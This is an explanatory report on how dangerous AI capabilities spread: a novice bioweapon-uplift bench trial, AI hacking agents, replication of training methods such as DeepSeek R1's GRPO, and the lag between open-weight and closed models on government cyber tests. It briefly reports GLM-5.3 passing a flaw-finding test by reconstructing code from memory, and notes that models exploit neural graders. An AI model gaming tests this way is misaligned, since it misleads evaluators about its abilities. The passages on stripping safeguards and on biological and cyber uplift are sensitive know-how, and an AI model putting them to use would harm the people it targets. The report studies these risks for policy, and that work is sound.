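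The five tasks together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The staff set goals but gave no instructions. Participants found their own methods, chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

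The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
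| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| A typical new task (later pooled analysis) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The headline result is based on only nine people who finished. If two more participants with models had finished, that group would have had a higher success rate than the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The trial rules out a gain that large, because its interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. But the planned rates also implied that models would slightly more than double the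 chance of success, and the interval in the first row of the table includes an increase of that proportion. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical new task of the same kind, it estimates that people with models would succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without them, with an upper limit of 2.62. The interval for completing the whole sequence of three central tasks has the same upper limit by coincidence, as it comes from a different calculation.

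Suppose 20 per cent of novices could do a task with the internet alone. The central estimate implies that about 28 per cent would succeed with models, but the interval runs from about 15 per cent, a slight disadvantage, to about 52 per cent, more than double the internet-only rate. The analysis gives an 85.5 per cent probability that models help at all, which is suggestive but well short of proof.

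The interval does make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely, and the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices much less help than that. This matters because in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

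A small advantage on each task could still add up over a long project. If three tasks were independent and models multiplied the success rate on each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by about 2.9. The researchers' estimate for the three central tasks is only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. It is probably lower in part because models didn't help with assembling DNA. A real weapons project would have many more steps, and it would also need materials, equipment and workspace, which the trial supplied.

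### Where the models helped and where they failed

People with models got further even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group succeeded. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it when the analysis included only participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

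This counts against a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected novices to find it difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos may teach manual technique better than text does, but they are also codified knowledge.

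The models did worst at helping participants choose the fragments and materials needed to assemble DNA, a step that takes little manual skill. They often gave wrong sequences and wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right things. A newer model may make fewer of these mistakes. On an *ABC-Bench* task in DNA design, Reflection AI found that three open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, succeeded in every attempt they completed. The test used only ten sequences, and nobody assembled the DNA in a laboratory.

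Novices may also have struggled to get good advice from the models. They didn't always know what to ask or when an answer was wrong, and about 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

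A trained biologist would know more about what to ask and which answers to distrust. The trial can't show how much models would help such a person, or a state programme that already employs experienced staff. The trial also didn't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisation, because all participants worked alone.

### Later studies and newer models

Zhang and colleagues used models from roughly the same period but set only written and computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were probably overlooking or rejecting some good answers.

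The contrast with the bench trial suggests that models help much more with finding an answer than with putting it into practice. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and counted success differently. The written study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, and 47 with technical training did the longer computer tasks.

Reflection AI ran a trial with newer, open-weight models before releasing Beam. It gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, and asked each to spend five hours writing a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. An expert then scored the plans. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 total.

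Both models beat human experts on the virology test, yet 17 of the 20 people using them scored zero. That fits the idea that a model's test score is a poor guide to what a novice can do with it. But refusals may explain some of the zeros. On a separate test, Beam refused about 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, though an attacker could remove those refusals.

Reflection AI's trial was too limited to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon. It had no group using only the internet, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure uplift from either. Nobody attempted laboratory work, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The company says it is in the early stages of bench trials for more capable models.

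No completed bench trial of 2026 models, open or closed, appears to have been published. The 2025 trial used only closed models, but its results are probably a fair guide to the best open models of that time, since fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on OpenAI's troubleshooting test. The results are a much less reliable guide to the models people can download now.

### Hacking without hands

Hacking requires much less hands-on human work than laboratory biology does. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and act on the results. It can write an attack, run it, read the error message and try again, often on a private copy of the target software. A program can make hundreds of attempts in parallel, whereas people who succeeded in growing cells in the bench trial typically needed three or four attempts over several weeks.

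Easy retries matter most when each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one per cent, four attempts give about a 4 per cent chance of success. OpenAI estimated 367 attempts per challenge for gpt-oss, which would raise the chance to more than 97 per cent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the advantage over laboratory work is still large.

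A working attack is also easy to pass on because it's software, which another person can copy and run without understanding how it works. In biology, one person's success in the lab doesn't give the next person the same skill, although a better protocol or a robot may help.

Quick feedback also makes it easier for developers to train hacking skill into the weights by reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In laboratory work, someone usually has to carry out each attempt and may wait days for the result, so models have learned about it mostly from written accounts. Automated laboratories could eventually narrow this difference by letting models practise experiments and receive the results directly.

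People still contribute to cyberattacks, for example by choosing targets, noticing when defenders have become suspicious and turning stolen access into money. But according to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states are already using AI tools to help with cyber operations.

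## Training methods: what technical reports pass on and what stays with engineers

Someone who downloads a model can use and adapt it, but can't necessarily build another one like it. That takes computing power, training data, a working method and people who have trained large models before. A technical report mainly supplies the method. It may also include the amount of computing power needed, and it usually describes the data without providing it. Readers learn from the engineers' experience only to the extent that the engineers wrote it down.

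### The two years it took to match GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights private, so anyone who wanted their own copy of such a model had to build it. Ben Cottier traced the attempts in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of nine case studies that he researched mostly in 2022. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but didn't share it. Meta's OPT-175B, which came after 23 months, was the first deliberate replication that both roughly matched GPT-3 and was shared. It scored about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 tests, and researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights.

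Cottier blames the delay mainly on the cost of computing power, and then on the difficulty of finding experienced people. Secrecy about the method doesn't explain it, because in all of the case studies the developers had published details of the model's design, training process and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step). DeepMind and Google already had the computing power and experienced people. He thinks they didn't know that such a large language model would be worth the money until GPT-3's success showed them, much as Fuchs's material gave the Soviet bomb team confidence in its design.

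| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15 to 130 million) | $6 million (4 to 10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. The cost of the final run fell about sevenfold in two years, but published knowledge and software may account for very little of the fall in this one cost. Meta had newer chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used. A sixfold gain alone would have cut the cost from $12 million to $2 million, and all other factors together would account for only the remaining $300,000 of the fall.

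That calculation is uncertain. The ends of the two intervals allow a fall of anywhere from about twofold to 22-fold. The sixfold efficiency gain from the chips is also an upper limit. If they were only three times as efficient in practice, other improvements must have cut the cost by a further factor of 2.4.

The cost of the final run is also a poor measure of a report's value, because a team that knows the right settings still has to do all of that run's computation. The team can, however, skip some of the earlier experiments. Cottier estimates that the cost of everything before the final run fell from about $37 million to $4.3 million, nearly ninefold. That is slightly more than the fall in the cost of the final run, which fits with Meta's team needing fewer experiments, but the estimates are too rough to prove it.

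Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters saves only about 8 per cent of the total computing cost of replicating a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI probably finished its own, smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, a month sooner because it copied GPT-3's hyperparameters. He estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more staff and money.

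Occasionally a published idea makes the final training run much cheaper. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Cottier calculates that following their advice would cut the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-3 to about a third. Meta had kept its model at GPT-3's size, so it didn't get that saving.

Cottier estimates that the core team needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of weights, including debugging at that scale. Four people with six months' experience each would meet that requirement. Money can partly replace skill. He thinks a team of four with about $10 million for computing could afford some failed attempts and inefficient training, whereas with $2 million it would have to get nearly everything right, and only the top three to seven laboratories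 had the people and hardware for that.

Tacit knowledge was therefore more of an expense than an absolute barrier in this case. The numbers are uncertain because Cottier relied heavily on his own best guesses, and he warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten.

### Related tools spread before the model does

Cottier observed a process he calls a "diffusion cascade". A developer keeps its best model private, but other people publish things that help to build it, such as datasets, smaller models, training software and papers on technique. Each of these supplies something that was missing for people who couldn't have attempted the model before, and eventually a second group has enough to build its own version.

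A model of GPT-3's size doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across many and keep them all busy. OpenAI did not release the software it used to do this, but Nvidia had published software for splitting up a smaller model, Megatron-LM, in September 2019 and later improved it for larger ones. Both Meta and EleutherAI used parts of it. Working with Megatron-LM still took skill. One of EleutherAI's main engineers found it frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have it.

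A cascade is difficult to stop because no single release looks decisive. Nvidia did not give away GPT-3 by publishing Megatron-LM, and most people who used the code had no interest in copying GPT-3. A developer that withholds only its weights can still expect others to catch up as the surrounding tools improve. To slow that process, many organisations would have to withhold useful software and data, mostly from people who would use them harmlessly.

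### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek made the weights downloadable and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

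*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple reinforcement learning method. DeepSeek gave its base model, V3, problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a simple program rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

The technique that decides how strongly to reinforce each attempt is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares an attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

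advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ignoring the format reward, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing useful from the problem. Besides the formula, a developer therefore needs many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for its particular model.

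DeepSeek first used this method without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same answer and was poor at general writing, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

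DeepSeek also explained some choices that rivals might otherwise have had to work out themselves. It graded answers to reasoning problems with fixed rules because the model could learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network grader. It also described two approaches it had tried early and abandoned. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately, which failed partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was right.

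The main omission from DeepSeek's R1 paper was the training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek had released neither this data nor the detailed settings for its main training stages. A later, much longer version of the R1 paper gives many of the settings, including the learning rate and the number of training steps. It also gives the number of problems of each kind that DeepSeek used, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming, and includes a few examples of the training data. Other developers can use this to decide what data to collect, but they still have to collect it themselves.

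The longer version puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This covers R1-Zero, R1 and the preparation of some data. It leaves out the salaries of the people who worked out the method and the cost of the base model, whose final training cost about $5.6 million at the same rental price, according to DeepSeek's report on V3.

### How quickly and how fully others reproduced it

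Other groups reproduced the method within about three months, but on a much smaller scale. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (April 2025) describes several attempts, including TinyZero (a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley) and SimpleRL-Reason (from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology). Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, set out to rebuild the whole process in public under the name Open-R1.

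The reinforcement-learning projects in the survey by Zhang and colleagues started from models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. R1 has 671 billion, about 21 times as many as the largest. These groups showed that others could make the method work, but none of them rebuilt R1. Some other projects in the survey avoided most of the work by training small models on R1's answers, a form of distillation.

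The smaller projects succeeded where DeepSeek's own early experiments with small models had failed. DeepSeek's models with 7 and 16 billion weights tended to repeat themselves and got no better at the AIME, so *DeepSeek-R1* recommends using large ones. Outsiders got good results with 7 billion weights or fewer, often by starting from Alibaba's Qwen models, some of which had extra training in mathematics. DeepSeek itself later had some success with a small Qwen model. Its earlier failure may therefore have depended on the starting model as well as its size. Similarly, the exact machining of the electrodes in Collins's laser proved unnecessary.

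Missing data slowed people down less than DeepSeek might have expected, because public collections of problems were good enough for others to get the method working. Zhang and colleagues list 16 collections for this kind of training, from groups including Microsoft, Tencent and ByteDance, with between about 1,000 and 773,000 problems each. Their quality varies, and nobody outside DeepSeek can compare them with DeepSeek's own data.

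By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) was describing R1's training process as the de facto reference for reasoning models. It also calls R1 "fully open-source", although DeepSeek didn't release the training data. It's unclear how much DeepSeek's paper sped up the method's spread, but probably not by much, since Moonshot published a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month.

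### Methods travel in both directions

The history of GRPO shows AI methods moving both ways between American and Chinese companies, though people sometimes describe their spread as a leak from American companies to Chinese ones.

OpenAI researchers published an earlier technique, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in 2017. PPO normally needs a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that GRPO uses the average of the group instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. The Agentica Project, a Berkeley group, then used GRPO to train DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model that it built from one of DeepSeek's releases. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers on the Chinese company Qihoo 360's Light-R1 project next used DeepScaleR to help find the harder problems in a pool of a million.

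The idea therefore went from the United States to China, back to the United States and then to China again, and researchers improved it or found a new use for it each time. It spread through public papers and downloadable models. If either country had stopped its developers from publishing, it would have slowed its own researchers too, because they were building on what came back.

### What developers seldom write down

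Modern technical reports still leave out much of what a competing engineer would most like to know. They often omit how much of each kind of text went into training (the data mixture) and how the developer cleaned the text. Small changes to the mixture can matter a lot, and finding a good one takes many experiments. Developers also have legal reasons to say little about where they got their text.

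Reinforcement-learning tasks are now at least as valuable. A useful task needs a problem, a setting where the model can work on it, and a reliable way to score the result. DeepSeek could check a mathematics answer with a simple program, but tasks for agents may involve whole copies of websites or software systems. Developers may describe the types of task they used but keep the tasks themselves private.

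Technical reports also rarely describe failed runs, and those that do may give little detail. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek doesn't say when its two failed attempts took place relative to R1-Zero. Readers can't tell whether the team gave up on them before or after finding something better.

Debugging is the least documented part of training. When a training run starts going wrong, the cause may be a faulty chip, a bad batch of text, a poor setting or an error in the code. Experienced engineers learn which to suspect first, often without being able to explain why.

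*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these omissions by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used but didn't in 2025, and Meta's score halved.

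Scores also varied widely among the companies that release weights. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and IBM and AI21 Labs together averaged 81. Wan and colleagues report that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

Competitors could have learned a lot from DeepSeek despite that low score, because only three of the 100 questions concern training methods. Most of the others cover matters such as labour practices, energy use and how the company enforces its rules. Those disclosures help the public hold a company to account, but few would help anyone build a model.

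### Projects that publish their logs

A few projects have published much more of their engineering experience. With OPT-175B, Meta released a logbook in which engineers recorded problems as they happened, often while working shifts to keep the training run going. The accompanying paper reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. When training became unstable, the team often went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate.

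The Allen Institute's OLMo project also publishes its training logs. Its researchers have traced some sudden disturbances in training to documents containing long runs of repeated text. An engineer who didn't know this might lose several days finding the cause.

Hugging Face has written guides to teach people how to train models. Its *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on a trillion tokens before realising that it was doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team found that several chips were using the same random starting numbers when they should have used different ones. It fixed the error and started the training again.

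| Project | Weights in the largest model | Training data | Record of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Descriptions, counts and a few examples | Two abandoned approaches and some failed small models |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | Names of the sources | Logbook kept during training |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | Released | Training logs and saved copies |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Public datasets, with proportions | Written account of bugs and a restart |

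These projects show that people can write down more of this knowledge than they usually do. The random-number error was hard to spot, and now anyone can read about it. Readers of the guide still have to notice when their own model is underperforming, and a new error may look quite different from this one.

The fullest records also come from fairly small models, or in Meta's case from an old one. Larger training runs use more chips and can fail in ways that a run for a 3-billion-weight model never would. No developer of a frontier-class model appears to have published a comparable account, so the engineers who have worked on those models still know things that are not public.

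### Why the spread of methods matters for safety

Developers can build some safeguards into a model before releasing its weights, but they can't do this for models that other people train with a published method. Those people can choose their own data and leave out any safeguards they don't want.

Leaving safeguards out lowers performance only slightly. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers in its later stages, using a separate grader built from 106,000 prompts. R1-Zero had none of that training, yet it scored 77.9 per cent on the AIME, against 79.8 per cent for R1. Someone who only wants the reasoning ability can therefore skip the later stages, though a company that wants to sell a pleasant and reliable product has good reasons to complete them.

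Published methods also become more useful when people combine them with open weights. A group starting from nothing would pay for both a base model and the reasoning training, about $5.9 million on DeepSeek's figures. With V3's open weights, it would pay only for the reasoning training, about $294,000, or a twentieth as much. Both figures assume the group makes no expensive mistakes.

Most criminals can't train a model from scratch even with a detailed technical report, because they lack the chips. The reports most help groups that already have money and hardware but lack experienced staff, such as a government starting its own AI programme or a company in another industry. If such a group trains its own model, other developers' filters and refusals don't constrain it.

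Cottier therefore wants leading developers to withhold their most important ideas, while still supporting some safety research outside those companies. He also thinks delaying publication can work. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, by his estimate, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine.

The opposing argument is that such secrets don't last long, so withholding them harms outside researchers for little benefit. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities or the research behind them about six months later. OpenAI kept o1's method private, but DeepSeek published one that achieved similar results within four months of o1's appearance. These cases suggest that secrecy delays other developers by months, which may be enough time to finish testing a model or fix a known vulnerability but won't stop a determined,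 well-funded developer from catching up.

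## How capabilities of closed models reach open-weight ones, and how quickly

Closed models usually reach a new level of performance some months before open-weight models do. Researchers measure this capability lag by choosing a test and a score, then calculating the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. Choosing a different test, or even a different score on the same test, can change the result by months.

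### A worked example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network for models to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI usually scores a model by the average number of steps it completes over ten attempts.

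Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, more than any model before it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested the open-weight Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 averaged 17 steps. The strongest open-weight model before K3, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, averaged 11.

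With the score fixed at 16, Opus 4.6 starts the clock on 5 February 2026, its release date. K3 stops it on 16 July, when Moonshot opened hosted access:

lag = 16 July − 5 February = 161 days, or about 5.3 months

Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, so anyone who wanted to download a model this good waited about 5.7 months.

| Average steps required | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
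|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | Kimi K3, 16 July | 5.3 months |
| 17 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3, 16 July | 3.3 months |
| 22 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | None by 16 July | More than 3.3 months |

Requiring one more step cuts the lag by two months. K3 still passes but Opus 4.6 doesn't, so the lag is measured from the next closed model, Mythos Preview, which averaged 22. Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations, and counting only publicly available models would move the starting date later still.

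K3's average also depends heavily on one attempt, the only one of ten in which it completed all 32 steps of the attack. If its average was exactly 17, the other nine attempts averaged about 15, below the 16-step mark. Results can also change between versions of a closed model. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the version it tested first.

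### The government tests of Kimi K3

The two institutes also ran K3 on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns credit for each stage, starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

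The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
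| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | None | Up to 7 in 10 |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model on these tests, but it was still far behind the best closed models. It had ranked third overall on a general index of AI performance at its release, so a model's general ranking is a poor predictor of how good it is at a particular dangerous skill.

The gap is probably smaller for an ordinary attacker than it is in the table. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but they stay on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

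UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones is also easier than a real network because it has no defenders, it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way through. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it access.

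### Why the estimates disagree

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it put open-weight models' average lag behind closed ones since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier.

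AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking as of July 2026. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On another test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

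AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because the next step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain such a long task.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public questions can get into training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. If this happens more with open-weight models than with closed ones, public tests will understate the lag.

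Other differences could explain part of that result. People who run private tests often access open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower the models' scores. Some closed developers have also had partial access to supposedly private questions, which would lengthen the measured lag.

The security company Irregular had a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether open-weight or closed models gain more from it.

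AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison doesn't account for differences in price. At advertised prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeded, and it did worse on this network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range closed model seven months older.

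Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so all these estimates cover only gaps that have already closed. In July, the leading closed models could achieve arbitrary code execution with about half the flaws in ExploitBench, while K3 and GLM-5.2 could not do so with any. No estimate made that month could include how long that gap would last.

### Estimates since the summer

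GLM-5.3 narrowed some of those gaps, but the newer lags are no shorter than the earlier ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a September test in which models reasoned about photographs of furniture assembly.

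Irregular's result suggests a longer delay. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, so the lag could be as much as nine months.

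Anthropic's comparison gives a shorter lag, of less than six months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits is similar to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic sells closed models and argues for mandatory testing of powerful ones, so it stands to benefit if GLM-5.3 looks alarming.

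In one test from November 2026, open-weight models showed no lag behind a closed one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security firm A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them, while GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent, a difference of one flaw in 14. A Security tested no Anthropic model. Each model worked inside the firm's own system from a supplied list of leads, so the result covers only part of the job of finding a flaw.

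| Estimate | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

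The table's rows measure different things, so reading them from top to bottom doesn't show that the lag is lengthening. On AISI's own tests, the lag in hacking was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then shortened. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap in general ability was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

### How distillation works

Open-weight developers can catch up faster by training their models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. The developer collects prompts that cover a skill it wants its model (the student) to learn, such as repairing software. It sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers, and discards the bad ones, for instance code that fails when run. Then it fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, tests it, and collects more examples of whatever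 the student still gets wrong.

A developer that has the teacher's weights can copy more than the text. At each point in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student can learn to match all of these by making the following sum, taken over every possible token, as small as it can:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) showed how much a "student" model can learn from a "teacher" model's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits by matching a larger network's probabilities, and left every picture of a 3 out of the student's training set. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned which features resemble a 3 from the probabilities the teacher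 gave to "3" for pictures of other digits. Closed services usually return little beyond the chosen text, so a student needs many more examples to learn as much.

Training on a model's text alone can still be very effective. *DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of teaching a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to reason. Reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1, brought it to 72.6 per cent with much less computing. But the Qwen model was far smaller than R1, and a developer whose own model is already close to the frontier has less to gain.

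Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation takes off the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need, but can't bring them level or put them ahead. He has a commercial interest, but the limit he describes is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers can copy only what that model can already do. Four to seven months is enough time to collect answers and train on them, but a good team could also develop the same capabilities without distillation in that time, so a short lag doesn't prove distillation.

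### The allegations against Chinese developers

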